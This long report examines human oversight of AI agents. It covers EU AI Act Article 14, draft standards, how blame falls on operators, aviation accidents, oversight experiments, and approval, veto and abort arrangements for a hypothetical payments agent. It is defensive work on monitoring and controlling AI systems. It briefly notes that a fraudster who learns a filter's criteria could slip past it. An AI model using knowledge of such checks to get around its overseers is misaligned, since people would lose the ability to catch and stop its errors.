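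If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Only the first unit has to meet that date, so the provider can keep selling the same model afterwards. If the company started using its translators' agent in November 2027, Article 14 would not apply the following month, but it could start to apply if the company later gave the agent the power to close accounts without a manager. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

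Official guidance is incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance was to follow. The omnibus requires the Commission to produce guidelines on several articles, including 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but it is based on the act as it stood in June 2024. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on AI agents as of early 2026.

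Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the technical detail. Once the Commission lists them, they give providers the same presumption of compliance that listed machinery standards give manufacturers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced EN 18286, on quality management, in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard. The standard touches on human oversight but mainly concerns how a provider manages its work.

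The most important standard for override and stop powers, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its contents list divides oversight measures into review after the event, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. It also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. It does not include approval of every action as a general category.

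The draft also covers the time available to react, overloaded operators, tests for automation bias and cases where no human could intervene in real time. These headings match many of the problems that pilots and drone operators faced. For biometric identification, the draft covers keeping reviewers independent and technical means of blocking unreviewed matches.

Providers should expect the first edition of the AI standards to have flaws. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which delayed AI standards can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version.

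### Can Article 14 protect the operator from blame?

An operator may have all the powers in Article 14 on paper and still be unable to use them. Critics call such a person a "liability sponge" because they take the blame for failures that others caused. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the act, sees the same danger in public authorities. Fink argues that civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the understanding or time to influence them.

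Others doubt that the act's demands on people are realistic. Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities", since the same people have to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, writes in *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025) that it is wrong to assume that operators know what to do, are able to do it or will have suitable intentions.

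Article 14 mainly places a duty on the provider, which must build in the conditions for effective oversight. Fink groups these conditions under the operator's authority, comprehension and environment. If the screen shows a manager a fraud score but not the invoices, the provider has failed in its duty even if the manager clicked "confirm". Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, and neither article imposes a duty on the operator personally.

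This reply is only partly convincing. The provider may leave some measures to the deployer, and an overworked manager may find it hard to prove which of the two failed. The article requires only that operators can remain aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy that requirement without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. These articles also don't stop an employer from disciplining a manager who missed an error.

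*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a moral argument against using operators in this way. It proposes that effective operators need enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit their role. It also says that a person is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, a well-meaning manager who can't see the invoices is neither an effective safeguard nor morally responsible for the wrong closure, so a company can't consistently deny managers the facts and then blame them for the result.

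Fink advises defining the purpose of oversight in advance and giving people tasks they can do well. People are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can listen to the person affected. The payments company could use separate software to look for duplicate invoices and have a manager call the translator before closing an account. Fink also warns against relaxing other safeguards because a human is present.

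### Do operators correct AI decisions?

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by an AI system that advised them (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job or loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they would work. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

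The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI for both hiring and lending. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 received advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. Their pay depended partly on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, and the researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

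Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

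Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. The Claude Code testers, by contrast, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But frequently rejecting advice is no protection if people reject the wrong advice. Gaudeul and colleagues argue that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support this only in part, because participants' preferences had about as much influence without AI as with it.

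The choices were quick, the payments were only a few euros, and no real job or loan was at stake. Professionals with proper training and more information about each applicant might do better. The experiment measured patterns across many choices, so it doesn't show how often a person would catch one serious error.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons for the poor results. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

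*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that a checklist based on Article 14 would be easy to use but might not show that oversight reduces risk. Participants in the experiment could see how the AI weighed each characteristic, had a warning about discrimination and could reject any recommendation with one click. This arrangement might well have passed such a checklist, even though the generic AI's discrimination affected the results.

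The payments company could run a similar comparison before it relies on its managers. It could take past fraud cases with known answers and record which accounts the agent would close alone, which managers would close without it, and which they would close together. It should then compare the errors both in total and for translators of each nationality. If managers using the agent wrongly close as many accounts as the agent does alone, their power to override it is not protecting the translators.

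## Deciding how much responsibility the operator bears after a harm

Suppose a manager at the payments company confirms a closure that the agent proposed, and an innocent translator loses three months' work. The translator wants compensation. The finance director wants to know whether to discipline the manager, who says the agent's mistake was impossible to spot. An investigator can handle both matters by asking six questions, which begin with the operator's position at the time and work back to earlier decisions:

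1. Did the operator have the right to stop the action?
2. Did the operator have a control that worked?
3. Was there enough time to use it?
4. Did the operator have the information needed to recognise that the action was wrong?
5. Could the operator have refused the role?
6. Who chose the arrangement?

The table shows how the answers affect each kind of responsibility. Laws differ between countries, so the last column lists only what a court is likely to consider.

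| Question | Causal responsibility | Moral responsibility | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stop | A click can cause harm whether or not the manager was allowed to refuse | It is hard to blame a manager for confirming a closure they had no right to reject | Contracts and procedures show what the manager's duties were |
| Working control | Without one, the manager's silence made no difference | A good excuse, unless the manager knew of the fault and kept quiet | The supplier or employer may be at fault |
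| Time | With too little, the manager's silence made no difference | A good excuse, unless the manager wasted the time | Overload counts against the employer |
| Information | An uninformed click still closes the account | A good excuse if the manager could not reasonably have found out | Fault often depends on what a careful person would have noticed |
| Freedom to refuse | No effect on what caused the closure | Freely accepting a hopeless task carries some responsibility | Depends on the contract and employment law |
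| Who chose the arrangement | The choice may itself be a cause | People who knew of its weaknesses share the blame | The translator may have a claim against the company or its supplier |

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the investigator should find out why. A manager who ran out of time has a good excuse if the company sent 400 cases that day, but not if the manager spent two hours shopping online.

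Suppose the manager could reject the closure with one click and had 20 minutes to decide, but the screen showed only a fraud score. The manager deserves little blame, because nothing on the screen distinguished this translator from a real fraudster. If the invoices were one click away and the manager never opened them, he or she deserves much more blame. The company might owe the translator the same compensation in both cases.

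### Responsibility without enough authority

Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every control action it may need. An airline captain is legally and morally responsible for the flight, yet the aircraft's computers can block some of the captain's inputs. The captain has to foresee conflicts with the computers, since it may be too late to overrule them once a conflict begins, but Olson argues that nobody can foresee every conflict.

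A China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 after such a conflict. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), the co-pilot accidentally activated a lever during the approach that selected go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. The pilots kept trying to land, pushing the nose down with the control column while the autopilot kept trimming the aircraft nose-up. Olson explains that the A300's design at the time did not let pilots override the autopilot by pushing against it, and that go-around mode also locked out their nose-down trim. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

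The pilots could have solved the problem by disconnecting the autopilot, but they didn't understand what the autopilot was doing and so didn't recognise the remedy in time. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that the investigators criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew's errors and training.

In 2001, prosecutors declined for a second time to charge four senior China Airlines officials with negligence over the 1994 crash (The Japan Times, *China Airlines officials again avoid charges over 1994 crash*, 2001). In December 2003, however, a court ordered the airline to pay about ¥5 billion in compensation (The Japan Times, *CAL won't appeal crash redress ruling*).

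### When blame exceeds control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how operators are blamed for the failure of automated systems over which they had limited control. Elish calls these operators moral crumple zones, and critics of the AI Act call them liability sponges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

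One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began. The operators had working controls but lacked the information to use them correctly.

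To show that an operator was blamed too much, an investigator needs evidence of how much control the operator had, because headlines show only whom people blamed. The payments company could give the translator's case to 20 other managers with the same training, screen and time limit, without telling them how it ended. It could then give the case to 20 more with the invoices on the screen. If 18 managers in the first group confirmed the wrongful closure but only four in the second did, then almost any manager would have made the mistake with the original screen, and a better screen would have prevented most of these errors. If the company disciplined the manager and left the screen unchanged, it would be blaming the manager for more than the manager controlled. If only two of the first 20 confirmed the closure, the manager would have a much weaker excuse.

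The crash of Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's examples, is harder to judge. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

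The pilots had the authority to act and working controls, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. But the information they received was confusing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back.

French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023, a court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies in May 2026. Its summary of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), mostly concerns the pilots' information and training:

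- Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor failure was and delayed warning airlines about it.
- Airbus's display did not explain the cause of the failure in its first seconds, and the company had not yet introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall.
- Air France had not trained its crews properly for the situation, and had not learned enough from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

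The court rejected the argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes it as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes too far, given the evidence of how much control the pilots had. The court's own summary notes that experts considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and that the Air France crews in the earlier incidents had not crashed. It is fairer to say that the pilots helped cause the crash and that the companies had made the pilots' mistakes much more likely. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies will appeal, and Airbus (2026) objects that investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019.

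Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

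The reaction was much faster in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. The driver may still have been at fault for not watching the road. But an employer should not announce who is to blame until it has answered all six questions.

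### How authority affects the sense of responsibility

An investigator might also ask operators how responsible they feel. Experiments suggest that the feeling depends heavily on how much operators had to decide or do, which is not the same as how much harm they could have prevented.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft that had to change heading whenever another aircraft blocked its path. At the lowest of four levels of automation, participants chose the new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry out the change. At the second, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also dialled the heading in and left participants only the button, and at the fourth it did everything.

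After nine trials at each level of automation, participants rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with each increase. Participants also estimated the delay between the command and a message showing whether it had worked. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they feel they caused the result, an effect called intentional binding. The estimates grew longer as automation increased, and longer estimates were strongly correlated with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84).

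The third level is a form of approval authority. Participants had the final say, as they did at the two lower levels, but they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre. An operator who says "the computer did it" may therefore be sincere even if the computer needed the operator's approval to act.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people felt after a harm. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

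Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about why it happened. The other three groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The one-action group also made better decisions in the first nine situations, because the action the AI left them was always a correct one.

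Participants with several options felt more responsible for the final crash, although nobody could have prevented it. They did not know it was unavoidable, and some actions looked plausible. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence that an operator could have stopped a harm. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference, to keep operators feeling responsible. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because this would not have resolved the emergency. The experiment had no real consequences, and its main question was only whether participants were "responsible for the crash", which could mean that they caused it or that they deserved blame.

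Orders can also weaken people's sense of control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, describes an experiment in which both the people who followed orders and the people who gave them felt less in control. If a finance director orders a clerk to clear the payment queue, both may feel less responsible for the result.

### Whom other people hold responsible

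Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed with a crew on board who would not need to use the steering wheel or pedals.

| Most responsible party | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
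|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

Thirty of the 34 respondents gave the same answer for both kinds of driving. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility on average. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that these judgements may reflect the duties people associate with the profession. But the survey was small and did not specify how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened, so it can't show that respondents blamed the crew for something unavoidable.

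People consider how much control someone had when they assign responsibility, but they still hold those who had no control partly responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues in which people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. They also cite two studies by Zhai and colleagues. In the first, people held drivers less responsible as automation increased, partly because the drivers seemed to have less control. In the second, people still held occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, in part because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

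### Should responsibility follow ability or role?

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. They do not think it is enough to give the final decision to someone who takes no real part in the assessment, such as a manager who merely signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations.

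The best argument for this view is that it is fair and useful. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not have prevented, and doing so does little to prevent the next harm. If the company dismisses a manager who saw only a fraud score, the next manager will see the same screen and probably make the same mistake. The director who chose the screen has the power to change it, and being held responsible gives them a reason to.

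The opposing view is that people can take on responsibility by accepting a role. United States aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this. The ambulance survey suggests that some fire service staff see their own work similarly.

The strongest argument for this view is that operators partly control their own abilities. If responsibility depended only on what operators could do at the critical moment, they could reduce their responsibility by neglecting their training or never learning how the system works. A captain who has accepted responsibility for a flight has a reason to practise, check the aircraft and refuse to take off if something is wrong. Passengers also rely on the captain to do these things.

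This argument assumes that the person understood the role and was free to refuse it. A captain can refuse to fly an unsafe aircraft, but a clerk who would lose their job for not clearing 1,000 invoices a day has much less choice. One respondent in the ambulance survey would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate a duty to respond to a harm from blame for it. A role can oblige someone to report a harm, explain what happened and help put it right, even if they could not have prevented it. Blame requires a fair chance to act differently, but that chance may have come long before the harm. The manager deserves some blame for the translator's loss if they knew when taking the job that the screen would hide the invoices, and could safely have refused or complained. A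 director who knew the same facts and could have changed the screen deserves more blame.

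## Changing an arrangement that leaves the operator powerless

If an operator had no real chance to prevent a harm, the organisation has to change the arrangement. The decision tree it used to assign responsibility also shows where to start:

1. Follow the course of events that led to the harm. At each point, ask whether the operator could still have prevented it and knew enough to do so.
2. Find the first point where the answer is no.
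3. Identify what the operator lacked there.
4. Change one feature of the arrangement to supply it.
5. Draw the tree again and recalculate how much harm the operator can prevent.

Suppose the clerk has just left for lunch when the payment agent announces that it will pay a forged invoice, and the 30-minute veto window closes before the clerk returns. A 65-minute window would give the clerk enough time to veto the payment.

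The manager who saw only a translator's fraud score lacked information, so more time with the same screen would not have helped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats authority, information, tools and time as separate requirements, and someone who lacks any one of them does not control the outcome.

The organisation should change one feature at a time because fixing one weakness can expose another. If managers no longer need the finance director's permission to reject a closure but still have only one minute for each case, the new calculation will show little improvement. The organisation should then reduce the number of cases.

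The calculation should also include harm that operators cause by stepping in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts the risks of human intervention as well as those of the AI system. At the payments company, harm from intervention includes honest suppliers going unpaid because the clerk refused their invoices.

### Six possible changes

| Problem | Change | In the payments office |
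|---|---|---|
| The operator does not answer in time | Reverse the default on silence | A payment to a changed account waits for approval |
| The action becomes irreversible too soon | Move the irreversible step later | The money stays in the company's own account for an hour |
| One disputed action holds up all the work | Hold only the steps that depend on it | One supplier's invoices wait and the rest go ahead |
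| The operator cannot recognise a wrong action | Show different information | The screen shows the account number from the supplier's last payment |
| Harm builds up faster than anyone can react | Set limits before work begins | The agent can send at most $15,000 a day to new accounts |
| Someone else can overrule the operator | Move responsibility to whoever holds the control | The finance director answers for payments released over the clerk's objection |

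Reversing the default is safe only where waiting does little harm, so the company might hold payments to changed accounts but not one for an electricity bill due that day.

Moving the irreversible step later lets the clerk stop more wrong payments. Under abort authority, with a recall that works half the time, the careful clerk stops 2.1 of the day's ten wrong payments. If the money stays in the company's account for an hour, and a cancellation in that hour always works, the abort becomes a veto, and a clerk who looks at the same share of payments in time stops 4.2.

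An agent can do other work while one of its actions is on hold for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes this arrangement in a design for business software that agents use. The system saves the action's exact details, sends a request to the approver and gives the agent an estimated waiting time. If the approver agrees, the system carries out the saved action from the point where it stopped. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

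Suppose the clerk disputes a supplier's new account number, and three invoices depend on it. Those three wait while the other 997 continue. Because the system has saved the details, the agent can't change the amount after the clerk has approved it. But the facts may change during a long wait, so before paying, the system should check that the supplier has not withdrawn the invoice.

New information helps most when it lets the operator test for a particular error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of its output was correct, some visibly failed and some contained silent defects. Participants often missed the silent defects but felt highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. Similarly, a good forgery will pass a clerk's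 generic check of an invoice's logo and layout, but the clerk can test for the fraud by comparing the account number with the previous one.

Limits can determine which actions reach the operator at all. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks a human if any of these conditions holds:

- Its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold.
- The action is irreversible.
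- The cost exceeds the agent's own spending limit.

The payments company couldn't use this rule unchanged. Almost every payment is hard to reverse, so nearly all 1,000 would go to the clerk. The agent may also be very confident about a well-made forgery. A new or changed account number would be a more useful condition.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes typical mismatches between people's roles and their powers, such as a reviewer who formally approves results but has no authority to modify them. It turns each mismatch into a requirement for the system or for the people who work with it. The organisation can give the reviewer the missing power or, if it does not want to give the operator more control, assign the responsibility to whoever has that power.

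In the payments office, the clerk's objection could block the payment until someone has phoned the supplier. If the finance director insists on being able to override the objection immediately, the log should name the director as the person who released the payment.

### A better arrangement for the payments

The careful clerk with a veto over every payment stops 4.2 of the day's ten wrong payments, while the rushed clerk who must approve every payment and clears the whole queue stops one. Suppose the company installs a filter that flags 100 of the 1,000 payments, including eight of the ten wrong ones. The flagged payments wait for the clerk's approval, and the other 900 pass through a veto window in which the clerk looks at one in ten. The clerk recognises 70% of the wrong payments that he or she looks at. These numbers are invented, like those for the other arrangements.

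wrong payments stopped by approval = 8 × 0.7 = 5.6

wrong payments stopped by veto = 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14

The total is about 5.7. The clerk looks at 190 payments a day instead of 600. If the 90 in the veto window still take 48 seconds each, the clerk has just over four minutes for each flagged payment, so 70% may be a cautious estimate.

On a normal day, the clerk answers every flagged payment, so the whole gain comes from the filter. The reversed default matters when the clerk is ill, because eight of the ten wrong payments then stay in the queue. All ten would go out if the clerk had only a veto.

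Honest suppliers benefit too. If the clerk wrongly refuses 5% of the sound payments he or she checks, about 30 a day go unpaid when the clerk can veto every payment, but only about nine under the new arrangement.

The result depends heavily on the filter:

| Wrong payments flagged, out of 10 | Stopped by approval | Stopped by veto | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
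| 4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the filter misses a wrong payment, the clerk's chance of stopping it drops from 70% to 7%. The new arrangement is better than a veto over everything only if the filter flags more than about 56% of wrong payments. A fraudster who learned what the filter looks for could push the share flagged below that level.

The veto window takes the clerk 72 minutes a day and stops only about one wrong payment a week. Spending that time on the flagged payments would do as much good if it raised the clerk's recognition rate from 70% to 72%. The company could also hire a second careful clerk and require approval for all 1,000 payments. The two clerks would stop seven of the ten wrong payments, so the company has to compare another salary with the cost of the 1.3 wrong payments a day that would otherwise go through.

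### Planted errors and stop drills

The company can't rely on these results until it measures how many wrong payments the filter flags and how many the clerk recognises. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, recommends starting from an independently established answer, keeping one verified copy and introducing one known error into another. The company could take a genuine invoice, confirm it with the supplier and change only the account number in a copy. It must also block the planted payment at the last step, in case the clerk approves it.

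The protocol compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly asks for an audit, and the company can adapt this comparison for its clerks. If they find the changed number only when told to look for errors, they have the information but do not use it in normal work. If they miss it either way, the screen or their training probably needs to change.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the filter's true rate precisely. If the filter flags eight out of ten, that rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%, so the filter might still be worse than a veto over everything. If it flags 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 67–89%, which is safely above 56%. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of error the company planted. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every failure of a flexible agent before it goes into use, so the company should add a new test whenever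 a real loss reveals a new kind of error.

A stop drill tests abort authority. The company can connect a copy of the agent to a dummy bank, give it a full day's queue and make it start paying every invoice twice. The clerk shouldn't know when this will happen. The drill ends only when staff have worked out which payments went out and restarted the agent safely. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) recommends using matched tasks to compare how quickly people recognise an anomaly, stop the system and recover. The company could do this by running equally difficult drills before and after a change.

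| What to record | Planted errors | Stop drills |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How many wrong payments the clerk opened and recognised | Whether the clerk noticed the fault |
| Time | From the announcement to the refusal | From the fault to the stop command, and from there to the last payment |
| Correct refusals | Wrong payments refused, and sound ones refused by mistake | Whether the clerk stopped the faulty agent and let a sound one run |
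| Recovery | How long it took to correct the supplier's record | How long it took to list the payments sent and restart safely |

The records should also include errors found later in real work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether and how a human reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects emerged, how serious they were and how long they went undiscovered. If the payments company finds more defects with the same amount of review, its agent may need closer oversight.

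Such tests take time and expertise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* suggests using a checklist first and running experiments where its results are unclear. It does not say how often to repeat them, though a software update or a change of staff is an obvious time to do so. It also warns that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. The company should therefore decide before the test what result would make it abandon the filter.

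In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter methods where it is low (EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist includes questions about logs, performance indicators, analysis of the root causes of failures, and operators' authority to override or suspend the system. Under this risk-based standard, the agent that closes translators' accounts needs more rigorous tests than the one that pays other companies' invoices.

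### What software can work out

Researchers have automated parts of the analysis for arrangements that are too large to work through by hand.

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, provide algorithms that check a player's strategy against everything the surroundings might do. LTLf is a logic for describing what happens over a finite series of steps. The algorithms distinguish three forms of responsibility:

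- **Active responsibility:** the player's strategy guaranteed the outcome, which was not inevitable.
- **Passive responsibility:** given what the surroundings did, another strategy would have avoided the outcome.
- **Inexcusable passive responsibility:** another strategy would have avoided the outcome and would have done at least as well in every other circumstance.

A clerk who ignores the notice of a forged payment is inexcusably responsible for the loss, because requesting a recall never makes the loss more likely and sometimes prevents it. The clerk is responsible in this sense even if nobody knows whether the other bank would have returned the money, although the same clerk was not responsible under the definition of counterfactual responsibility.

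The researchers illustrate an excuse with a robot that looks after a plant. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once a day, and the robot waters it in the morning before it rains in the evening. Doing nothing would have been better that day but worse on a dry one. The robot has an excuse because neither watering nor doing nothing is at least as good as the other in all weather. A clerk who can't tell a forged invoice from an honest one also has an excuse, provided the harm includes leaving honest suppliers unpaid.

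These checks can run before anyone acts as well as after a harm, so a designer could repeat them for each version of an arrangement. The computing time grows moderately with the size of the strategy, but in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the size of the description of the surroundings, which can make a detailed model impossible to check.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) assigns responsibility for a failure that has already happened. Its program, SVaBResp, takes a model of a system's possible states and moves, and one course of events that ended in failure. It keeps that course fixed except at selected states and tests whether different moves there could have avoided the failure. It then uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the states or larger parts of the system.

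Testing every combination is feasible only for up to about 30 states or parts. For larger models, the program can start with big blocks of states and split only those that affect the result.

The researchers tried this on a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges, where there could be more clean results than clean samples. In less than 30 seconds, the program assigned half the responsibility to Centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler. Centrifuge 5 contained the error, a wrong comparison sign that let it stop before its three minutes were up. The scheduler was responsible only because it could have kept samples away from that centrifuge. Someone still had to read the code to find out which was faulty.

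SVaBResp doesn't accept models with probabilities. It could show where a clerk loses the power to stop a payment, but not how often the clerk is away when that happens. People also have to decide what counts as harm and which repair is worth making.

Neither group reports redesigning a real approval, veto or abort arrangement. The laboratory was a computer model, and De Giacomo and colleagues describe their work as theoretical and concerned with the acting agent's view, not the designer's. There appears to be no published case of an organisation using such tools for this purpose. For now, the payments company would probably learn more by drawing trees for its worst losses by hand and estimating the probabilities from its logs.

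### Setting limits in advance or intervening

An agent may act so often that nobody can usefully review each action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's emails an hour, so approving each one would defeat the agent's purpose. The agent declines some meetings, each time for a good reason, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. The pattern becomes visible only after the students have missed their meetings.

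Baum and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, the person in charge should set out its purposes, what it may and may not do, which values and duties it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. For example, the research leader could write that supervising students takes priority over talking to journalists, and that the agent must ask before it declines a second request from the same student. Afterwards, the leader reads the records and revises the instructions.

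This also helps show who must answer for a failure. The person in charge is responsible if the instructions were inadequate or nobody read the records. The provider is responsible if the software could not put the instructions into a form the agent could follow, or if the agent did not keep to them. Baum and colleagues hold that the research leader owes the students an explanation even if the instructions were reasonable and nobody is to blame.

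Limits work even when no operator is watching. Suppose a fraudster sends ten forged invoices for $4,000 each, all with new account numbers, while the clerk is at lunch. A daily cap of $15,000 on payments to new accounts lets three through, so the company loses $12,000 instead of $40,000. But the cap applies to honest invoices too, so it then delays payments to honest new suppliers for the rest of the day. A clerk who compares the invoices with the company's orders might stop all ten forgeries.

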